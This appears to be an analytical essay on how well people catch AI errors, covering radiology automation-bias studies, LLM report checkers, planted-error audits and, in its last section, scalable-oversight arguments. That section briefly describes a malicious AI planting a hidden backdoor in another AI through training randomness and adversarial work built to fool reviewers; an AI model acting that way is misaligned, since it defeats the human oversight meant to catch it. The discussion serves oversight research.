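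It isn't clear whether radiologists would do better or worse in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that no patient's care was at stake and that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, but someone who sees a wrong suggestion every three or four mammograms has more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one a week. Ten correct suggestions are also a much shorter track record than years of using a mostly accurate tool.

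### Real software that was sometimes wrong

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans with the software and without it, at least four weeks apart. When they had the software, they looked at its marks first. Ten of the scans had at least one false alarm, and the radiologists judged those spots as follows:

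| Radiologists | "Certainly no aneurysm," without AI | "Certainly no aneurysm," with AI | Advised a follow-up MRI, without AI | Advised a follow-up MRI, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

Only the inexperienced readers' changes were statistically significant. These readers also gained the most from the software, finding 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, so V was 76% of D, close to the ratio for trainees' drafts.

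The study had only three readers at each level of experience, so it is weak evidence that experience protects people. It also didn't test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers assumed the company had designed the software to miss very few and weren't worried about misses.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested whether readers catch cancers that the AI misses. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised false alarms in another 14. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

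The AI's false alarms seem to have made the readers more accurate. They correctly cleared 39% of the cases it wrongly flagged when they used the AI, and 21% without it. Experienced readers may be used to dismissing marks. The marks could also be reassuring, because each came with a suspicion score, which could be as low as 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman before seeing the marks, and only two did afterward.

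However, both changes would also appear if the readers had simply recalled fewer women in the second round. Everyone did the unaided round first, so the study can't rule this out. The eye-tracking data don't settle the question either. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' eyes fixed on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI, a statistically significant but small difference.

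People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Knowing the source may not matter much when the advice is good. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that an AI had correctly marked. In seven of those cases they knew the marks came from an AI, and in the other six they didn't.

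### Planted errors in written answers

Sánchez also describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult a language model while working on six written cases. For some of them, the researchers put serious errors into the model's suggestions for three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

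*EduPanel (2026)* measured both s and the false alarm rate (f). Experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

If 5% of an AI's ratings were wrong, experts who performed like this would catch 22 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 ratings and raise 95 false alarms. They also might not act on what they noticed. The experts changed their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right.

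### Does attention fade over a session?

Reviewers can miss an error because they defer to the AI, because their attention has faded, or because errors are so rare that they have stopped expecting one. The experiments above mostly test deference, because the AI in them was often wrong. Fading attention and rare errors would matter more for someone who spends the day checking an AI that is nearly always right.

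During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same decline among 360 experts in English breast screening, using the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. They found no significant change in the cancer detection rate, even after an expert had read 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break. The experts did get faster as they went, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.

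The data can't rule out a modest decline in cancer detection. The confidence interval is narrow for each additional five women, but when extended over 200 women it ranges from a 21% fall in the odds of detecting a cancer to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that the detection rate fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases.

Some laboratory results are much worse. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalyzed six earlier experiments. Sensitivity fell by 8 percentage points over the course of 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over the course of 100 chest CT scans, but rose by 15 points in short sessions of 27 mammograms. The CT images scrolled at a fixed speed, while the English experts could slow down or take a break whenever they liked, which may be why their performance held up better.

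### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. People who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

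Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal work of a hospital where about 0.3% of women screened had cancer. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed.

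Cytologists, who look for abnormal cells, show a similar pattern. When half the images of cervical cells were abnormal, a group in Boston missed 17% of the abnormal ones and a group in South Wales missed 27%. When only 2% or 5% were abnormal, the Boston group missed 30% and the South Wales group missed 42%.

The mammogram experiment can't fully separate the effect of rarity from that of the setting. In the single session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that an unnecessary recall would have no consequences. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. The cytology experiments avoid most of this problem because they tested both rates in the laboratory.

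*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) offers another explanation for the laboratory results. People who keep answering "no target" may do so too quickly when one appears, and letting them correct their last answer eliminated many of the misses. Hasty answers probably account for a smaller share of misses in a hospital, where a radiologist takes longer over each case.

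An AI's errors can be much rarer than the cancers in these experiments. In German breast screening, radiologists found cancer in only about 0.013% of the examinations that an AI had tagged as normal. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from an airport security game to study searches for targets nearly that rare. Players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The gap between those detection rates is large, although radiologists have far more training than the players.

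If AI cleared the easiest scans, cancer would still be rare among the rest. Wolfe notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of women have cancer and AI removes half of the scans, the rate among the remaining scans rises to only 0.8%.

Adding reviewers can even increase the share of errors missed if they decide by majority vote. If each of three people independently misses 60% of the errors, the majority misses 65%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI (2026)* found that, in one of its experiments with people labeling images, pooling more judgments increased the share of targets missed when only 10% of the images contained the target. Investigating every case where any reviewer objects would avoid this but produce more false alarms.

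### What happens to the check as the AI improves

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, handling a flag takes 5 minutes, and an escaped error does as much harm as losing 2,000 minutes. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, checking is worthwhile only if s, the share of errors the reviewer catches, is above 2 ÷ (e × 1,995), where e is the AI's error rate. The table compares a reviewer who always catches 70% of errors with one who catches a smaller share as errors become rarer. The second reviewer's detection rates are invented.

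| AI error rate (e) | Minimum s for the check to be worthwhile | Checking time per error caught if s stays at 70% | Second reviewer's s | Checking time per error caught by the second reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 2.5% | 71 minutes | 70% | 71 minutes |
| 1% | 10% | 286 minutes | 50% | 400 minutes |
| 0.4% | 25% | 714 minutes | 30% | 1,667 minutes |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1,429 minutes | 20% | 5,000 minutes |

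As the AI improves, the s needed to make a check worth doing rises, while the second reviewer's s falls. At an error rate of 0.2%, only the first reviewer's check is still worth doing.

*Flow-by-Flow (2026)* similarly argues that verification can become more expensive as AI becomes more accurate. It cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which an employer has to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI improves.

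Patients can still benefit from the better AI. With the second reviewer, the share of reports that go out with errors falls from 1.2% in the first row to 0.16% in the last. That share rises only if the reviewer's miss rate rises faster than the AI's error rate falls. For example, if the AI's error rate halves from 4% to 2% but reviewers relax and catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, the share rises from 0.8% to 1.2%.

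Making the AI's errors rarer is unlikely, by itself, to increase the total number that reviewers miss. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, cancers were about 50 times rarer in the hospital than in the single session, but the share missed was only 2.5 times as high. Growing deference is the bigger worry, because a small improvement in the AI could make reviewers trust it much more.

### Too much trust or too little?

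The evidence that radiologists follow wrong suggestions seems to conflict with the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found. Other research has also found that doctors underuse good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These studies asked different questions:

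| Study | What the AI supplied | How often it was wrong | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues | One category | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
| Kim and colleagues | Marked spots | False alarms on half of the scans | Suspicion of the false alarms |
| Taib and colleagues | Marked spots with scores | Wrong on 28 of 60 cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
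| Agarwal and colleagues | Probabilities | Less often than most of the radiologists, by the experts' standard | Change in probability estimates, right or wrong |
| GPT-4 trial | Answers in a chat | Its median score was 92% | Overall quality of reasoning |

Someone can give an AI too little weight overall and still be misled by it. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 30% and orders follow-up above 33%. The AI's estimate is 80%. If the radiologist moves 18% of the way toward the AI's estimate, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the new estimate is 39%, and the patient gets follow-up. If the AI was wrong, researchers studying wrong suggestions would count this as automation bias. But a perfect reasoner might have moved much further, so researchers studying all the AI's predictions could count the same behavior as neglect.

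The form of the advice probably matters too. A radiologist can copy a BI-RADS category into a report, but has to work out how to combine a probability with their own judgment. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians also had to think of useful questions before the model could help them.

Finally, experienced readers seem to doubt an AI more when it flags something than when it flags nothing. London arbitrators dismissed many cancers that an AI had correctly flagged. With AI, Taib and colleagues' readers rejected more false alarms than they did without it, but they also found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed. If this pattern is general, experienced reviewers will be better at catching an AI's false alarms than at finding what it missed. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study don't fit the pattern, because they took false alarms seriously.

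Average accuracy can improve even if reviewers rarely notice the AI's mistakes, because an AI that is usually right can do more good than harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and were better at telling the two groups apart with AI than without it.

### Reading first

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises residents to form their own opinion before opening the AI's output. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes this as the easiest protection against anchoring on the AI's answer.

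Showing radiologists the AI's result only after they have examined the image should help with deference, since a result they haven't seen can't lead them to stop searching early. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* cites evidence that people search differently if the computer's marks appear only after they have examined the mammogram. But radiologists can still change a correct answer once they see the AI's.

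A radiologist who reads the images before seeing the AI's answer does the whole search and then also has to consider that answer, so V is at least as large as the time needed to search without AI. The AI may still be worthwhile as a second opinion, and it could still save time on writing.

### Showing uncertainty and warning people

According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, explaining the system's reasoning to them, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment did not test any of these measures.

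Showing reviewers probabilities alone doesn't seem to be enough. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw them and still combined them badly with their own judgment, and Taib and colleagues' readers saw suspicion scores. Such scores can also be hard to interpret; Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. A Dutch team used the AI's uncertainty to decide which mammograms radiologists should read. This looks more promising because nobody has to weigh the number case by case.

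The wording used to present a tool may help reviewers notice its errors. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that people detected more cancers when researchers presented the tool as fallible, and *The message matters* found that changing the wording of a tool's recommendations affects the detection of rare cancers.

Accountability could make radiologists too reluctant to overrule the AI. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the legal risk. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine alarms from such software will be real. Radiologists who feared being sued for overruling the AI would therefore order many unnecessary scans.

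### Planting known errors

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely slip known cases into radiologists' work to measure how many they miss. Airport security already does this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of bags. A hospital could check the people who review an AI's drafts by planting drafts with known errors.

This is the most direct way to measure s, and it takes far less work than searching for natural errors. Planting 80 errors takes 80 drafts however rare natural errors are, while at an error rate of 5% an auditor would have to search about 1,600 drafts to find 80. The estimate still won't be very precise. Evans and colleagues' 50 planted cancers gave a miss rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%.

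The planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the EduPanel experiment, s ranged from 29% to 55% depending only on the size of the error, so a hospital that planted obvious errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones. Using drafts with real AI errors would help, but it would leave out errors that nobody ever found.

Planting errors too often also distorts the result, because reviewers who see more errors expect more. Evans and colleagues roughly tripled the share of mammograms with cancer, from about 0.3% to 1%. If an AI erred in 0.1% of drafts, planting an error in one draft in 100 would make errors about 11 times as common. The hospital has to keep planted cases out of real patients' records. Evans and colleagues gave theirs fictitious names and blocked official reports on them.

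Telling reviewers what they missed might improve s as well as measure it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most of the remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory didn't reduce misses of rare targets. The exception was a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. Some evidence suggests that this also helps airport screeners, but Wolfe's team had not tried it in radiology.

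### Limiting workload

The English data are evidence against strict limits on how long a radiologist can read without a break. The experts' recall rate rose again after a break, with no clear gain in cancer detection, so forced breaks could cause more false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite similar evidence from an airport study, in which screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could choose when to rest detected fake threats as often as those limited to 20 minutes.

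Workload limits may still be useful. Both studies concern time since the last break, whereas the American limits on cervical slides cap how many one person can screen in a day. Radiologists who had to check twice as many AI drafts per day might hurry through each one, and the English data don't show how that would affect s.

### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

If routine AI use erodes the skill needed to find errors, even a reviewer who ignores the AI's answer could miss more of them. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It measured how often doctors at four Polish centers found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, during a colonoscopy. The centers had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the study counted only colonoscopies done without it.

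In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterward, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points and remained after adjustment for other factors.

The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients. Sánchez notes that the patients may have changed, or that the season or a longer trend may have affected the results. For example, if doctors preferred to use AI on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer adenomas in the other patients without becoming less skilled. The adjustment may not have fully removed such differences.

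The doctors may instead have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI's help. That might be easier to reverse. Three months of follow-up can't distinguish a temporary change in habits from a lasting loss of ability.

Patients seem to benefit while the AI is on. In two randomized trials that Sánchez cites, the AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Those gains are larger than the 6-point drop in Poland, so a doctor who always has the AI could lose some unaided skill and still find more adenomas. But the loss of skill would make the doctor less likely to notice adenomas the AI misses.

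## Using AI to check written reports

A large language model can read finished reports and flag possible errors, so that a person examines only the flagged reports. The model costs a cent or less per report and doesn't miss more errors when errors are rare. But most of these checkers process only the text, which limits the errors they can find.

### What the text can reveal

Some errors are visible in the report's wording. The findings may describe a fracture in the left hand while the impression puts it in the right, or a lesion may measure 1.2 centimeters in one place and 1.2 millimeters in another. Even these checks can require some knowledge of anatomy. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who has X-rays of the chest and the left shoulder. A broken right collarbone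 makes sense in the chest section, because a chest X-ray shows both collarbones, but in the left shoulder section it must be a mistake.

Other errors leave no trace in the text of the report. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) point out in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* that a report can omit fluid around the lungs without contradicting itself. Most of the serious discrepancies in the Nottingham study were omissions, and a checker that had only the text would have had little chance of catching most of them.

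Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, give a rough idea of how many corrections a checker that reads only the text would miss. They collected 4,480 reports that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had corrected. They excluded misdiagnoses, disputed cases and reports that needed another look at the images, which left 1,363. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 89% of the errors in the main test set. If the text of the excluded reports didn't reveal their errors, the model would catch only about 27% of everything the radiologists had corrected. DeepSeek-R1 had also helped to identify the errors in the first place, which may have inflated its score.

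Cheng and colleagues try to get around the limit by giving the checker information about the image. An image classifier scores the X-ray for nine findings, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. The model correctly judged whether the two agreed in 98.5% of cases, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules. However, the test paired reports with scores from other patients' X-rays and didn't measure whether the reports were right. If the classifier misses a lesion, so will the checker. The classifier is in effect a second reader of the image, and the check works badly if both readers tend to miss the same things.

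### Three ways of checking 1,000 reports

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tested text checkers on 1,000 reports from a public database, divided equally among X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They compared three systems:

1. With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3 model read the whole report, looked for errors and tried to weed out false alarms.
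2. With two steps, a much cheaper model first removed everything except the findings and impression. Then o3 did the same job as before.
3. With three steps, o3 listed possible errors in the shortened report, and a separate prompt had it reconsider them.

Two physicians judged every flagged report, and two radiologists made the final decision. The labor costs below assume that a radiologist earning $4.74 a minute spends one minute on each flag.

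| Per 1,000 reports | Single prompt | Two steps | Three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports flagged | 192 | 164 | 88 |
| Real errors found | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.159 |
| Flags per real error | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| Model cost | $9.72 | $6.85 | $5.57 |
| Labor cost | $910 | $777 | $417 |
| Total cost per real error | $77 | $60 | $30 |

The positive predictive value is about 6% for the single prompt (12 real errors in 192 flags) and 16% for the three-step system (14 in 88). The difference between 12 and 14 errors could easily be chance. The main gain is that the radiologist has 104 fewer flags to check.

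The model accounts for only about 1% of the total cost, so choosing a cheaper one can raise the total if it produces more flags to check. When Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced o3 with o4-mini, the three-step system found 12 errors and its positive predictive value fell to 0.081, which implies about 148 flags, 60 more than with o3. Checking the extra flags would cost $284 of a radiologist's time, while the cheaper model could save at most $5.57.

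Many of the false alarms came from reading the reports too literally. One report described the great vessels as normal in the chest section and a compressed vein in the abdomen section. The first two systems flagged this as a contradiction, but the three-step system didn't.

The false alarms that remained were harder to dismiss. In a sample of 30, 16 were flags on acceptable wording and 13 were claims of a discrepancy without good grounds. These may take longer to judge than a flag about a date in the header. The labor saving would disappear if each flag from the three-step system took more than about 2.2 times as long to judge as one from the single prompt.

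### The errors that nobody flagged

These results don't give the detection rate, s, because nobody checked the 912 reports that the three-step system left unflagged. The team also had no list of known errors to compare with, because it had chosen reports that doctors had not marked as wrong. The 14 errors found could be nearly all the errors in the reports or a small fraction of them. The three systems found almost the same errors, but this is weak evidence that they missed few, because all three relied on o3.

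Reading a sample of the unflagged reports would help, but the sample would have to be large. Suppose someone carefully read 100 of the 912 and found no errors. The rest could still contain about 25 errors (at 95% confidence), in which case the system would have caught only 36% of all errors.

The same problem affects a checker in everyday use. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes software that alerts radiologists at a hospital in Wuhan to errors such as misspellings, wrong sides and organs that don't fit the patient's sex. After the hospital introduced it, the error rate in finished reports fell from 4.19% to 0.85%. But the team couldn't read all 1.4 million reports by hand, so these rates apparently come from the software. If so, the rate would fall whenever radiologists fixed what the software flagged, even if the errors it missed remained just as common.

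When radiologists read 1,000 of the earlier reports by hand, they found 506 errors, of which RadCLARE detected 437. That many errors is hard to reconcile with the baseline error rate of about 4%, unless those 1,000 reports were unusually bad.

### Real errors in Chinese hospitals

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on how often AI misses errors in reports. Two senior radiologists read the text of all 95,582 reports in the main dataset, from a hospital in Kunming, without seeing the AI's output. They found errors in 4,431 (4.6%). Alibaba's Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct, so a person would have to check about 1.1 flags per real error.

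This is much better than 0.159 partly because errors were more common. The three-step system wrongly flagged 7.5% of the reports in which reviewers confirmed no error. At that false alarm rate, a checker that caught nearly every error in Kunming would have had a positive predictive value of about 0.39. The rest comes from Qwen3's much lower false alarm rate, about 0.5%. Definitions probably matter too, because Wang and colleagues counted typing mistakes as errors, while Kim, Lee and colleagues counted flags about them as false alarms.

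The 99% covers only errors that the two radiologists recognized, and they often disagreed at first. The published agreement figures imply that both marked about 3,800 reports as wrong and that they disagreed about another 2,000. Errors that both radiologists and Qwen3 missed don't appear in the results.

Still, Qwen3 did far better than three less senior radiologists on 300 reports with known errors. It found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45–67% for the radiologists, and took 6 seconds per report, compared with about a minute for them. An error that a radiologist noticed but put in the wrong category counted as a miss, so the radiologists' scores understate how many errors they noticed.

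*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of reports from Guangzhou, falls between these results. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 207 of 800 real reports, and 117 of the flags (56.5%) were correct. The study treats 117 as the total number of errors, but the model probably missed some, since it missed 16% of the errors that researchers had planted in other reports.

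There is less evidence about newer models. Wang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 of the reports, and chose Qwen3 because it was the most accurate, at 96%. But calling every report error-free would have been right roughly 95% of the time, so accuracy was a poor way to choose between the models. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

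### Why planted errors give different answers

Planting errors avoids the problem of unknown misses, but, as with human reviewers, the results depend on which errors researchers plant and how many.

Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made four altered copies of each of 256 reports, with a different type of error in each copy:

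| Planted error | GPT-4.1 detected | Llama 3.3 detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong anatomical location | 68% | 52% |
| Physically impossible finding | 41% | 31% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | 79% | 67% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 78% | 66% |
| All errors | 66.5% | 54.0% |

One impossible finding was "metal calcifications" in the brain. A radiologist is unlikely to write that, but dictation software can produce nonsense, as in Brady's toe X-ray example.

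The models probably could have done better with examples. They were given none, and in the emergency study, six sample reports raised DeepSeek-R1's detection rate from 61% to 84%. But the test included no error-free reports, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether either model would be useful in a hospital.

Weng and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both planted and real errors of side. A radiologist had labeled all the real reports, so the misses are known:

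| | Planted errors | Real errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 1,778 | 1,804 |
| Reports with an error | 889 | 18 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 89% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 3% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.979 | 0.219 |

GPT-4o was only slightly worse at recognizing real errors, but most of its flags were now wrong. Even if the false alarm rate had stayed at 2%, the positive predictive value would have fallen to about 0.30 because real errors were so rare. In a combined method, GPT-4o extracted the body parts and sides from each report, and fixed rules then checked for mismatches. This method found as many real errors as GPT-4o alone, 16 of 18, with 23 flags instead of 73.

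Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, found a similar gap with head CT reports. GPT-4 caught 84–89% of planted errors. In 10,000 unaltered reports it found 96 real errors, but its positive predictive value was only 0.05, so someone had to sort through about 1,900 flags to find them.

Specialized training may be a cheaper way to reduce false alarms than using a bigger model. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions between the findings and the conclusions of reports. Given no examples, three large general models wrongly flagged 14–18.6% of clean reports. A tiny model trained on the hospital's own reports wrongly flagged 5.8% and caught 95% of the errors. If 1.4% of reports contained errors, the tiny model would raise about 5 flags per real error, compared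 with 13 for the best general model. But it was trained on the same kinds of planted errors as those in the test, so it may do worse on real ones.

### When sorting alarms pays

An automatic check changes the radiologist's job from reading every report to sorting alarms. Because the model costs so little, checking time (V) almost disappears from the formulas for the cost of a check, and the main cost is handling flags (R). Compared with no check, sorting the alarms is worthwhile if

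L > R ÷ positive predictive value

where L is the loss from an escaped error. If a flag takes a minute to handle, the average error has to cost more than 16 minutes with the single prompt, or about 6 minutes with the three-step system. An error that could lead a surgeon to the wrong kidney easily passes that test, but a harmless misspelling doesn't. A hospital could therefore save time by hiding flags about spelling.

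Whether sorting alarms is better than reading everything depends on the misses. Suppose a radiologist takes a minute to read each of the 1,000 reports and catches 80% of the errors that the text can reveal. The three-step system needs only 88 minutes of the radiologist's time and catches 14 errors. The number of errors in the table is invented, because nobody knows the real one:

| Errors in 1,000 reports | Caught by sorting alarms | Caught by reading everything | Extra time per extra error caught |
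| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14 | 16 | 456 minutes |
| 60 | 14 | 48 | 27 minutes |

Few hospitals would pay for the extra reading in the first case, but it could be well worth the time in the second. The system's positive predictive value is 0.159 in both cases, so a hospital that measured only how often the system's alarms were correct could not tell which case it was in.

These calculations also assume that the radiologist recognizes every real error the software flags. If radiologists dismissed half of these errors, as in the pathology example, the three-step system would lead to only 7 corrections per 1,000 reports, at about $60 each instead of $30.

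## The argument that people can supervise AI by checking its work

In most of the medical studies, the person checking could have done the work alone, but Jan Leike's argument is about work that people may not be able to do well enough themselves. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike applies the claim that evaluation is easier than generation to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He proposes that researchers build an AI that can make faster progress on alignment than they can, and then spend their time judging what it produces, instead of having to solve the problem for every future system.

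Some methods of scalable oversight rest on the same claim. In recursive reward modeling, people judge an AI's work with help from other AI systems, and those judgments train the AI. Better AI can then help people judge harder work. In debate, two AIs argue over an answer and a person decides who won. Leike thinks that if evaluation is the easier job, a person with AI help has an advantage over a similarly smart AI that produces the work. Leike expects this advantage to last long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely. In an encouraging early result, people who had an AI's critiques found 50% more flaws than people working unassisted.

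Leike's examples of easy evaluation include sports, smartphones, employees' performance and academic research, which has the best numbers. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Separate committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

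By these figures, the cost of checking (V) is about 1% of the cost of doing the work (D), compared with roughly 80% when radiologists checked drafts by trainees or radiographers. But the committees' 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee rejected 46% of the papers the other accepted. The committees were also deciding what to publish, so we can't infer much from their agreement about how many of the papers' errors they caught.

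Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked.

Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in another AI by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If a program might be dangerous to run, the reviewer has to judge it by reading alone. Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw, which would make V larger than D.

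### A program that halts

John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a simple counterexample to the claim that checking work is always easier than producing it. Some computer programs eventually halt and others run forever. It is easy to write one that halts, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will halt.

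Wentworth thinks that people's intuitions about checking come from a special class of problems called NP, which are roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, and Leike cites this as support. Wentworth answers that this doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

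One commenter replied that a reviewer can send back a confusing program and ask for one that obviously halts. Another pointed out that whoever supplies the program can also supply a proof that it halts, and the reviewer can reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

In the running example, a check takes 4 minutes and doing the work takes 10, so a reviewer who keeps sending work back for new attempts still saves time if they reject fewer than 60% of attempts. Whether this is safe depends on the detection rate and on how often the AI gets the task right. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 1.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. On a very hard task where the AI is wrong 90% of the time, the reviewer accepts 270 wrong answers and 98 correct ones in every 1,000 attempts, so 73% of the accepted answers are wrong.

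Wentworth answers the commenter that an adversary will look for work that fools the reviewer, and that a reviewer who feels no doubt has no reason to send anything back. Wentworth adds that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The commenter replies that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error meant a death sentence, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result.

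Each point is right for some values of L, the loss from an escaped error. A meaningful chance of detecting errors is enough when they do limited harm or when the threat of being caught discourages them, but not when one escaped error could be catastrophic.

The commenter's best argument is that people can use a second AI to look for problems. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but in practice quite easy to confirm a correct report of one. The commenter looked at some entries in a contest for hiding malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. Wentworth thinks this is weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice the flaws that are hard to recognize. The commenter answered that software avoids this problem, because someone who finds a real vulnerability can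 demonstrate it by attacking the program.

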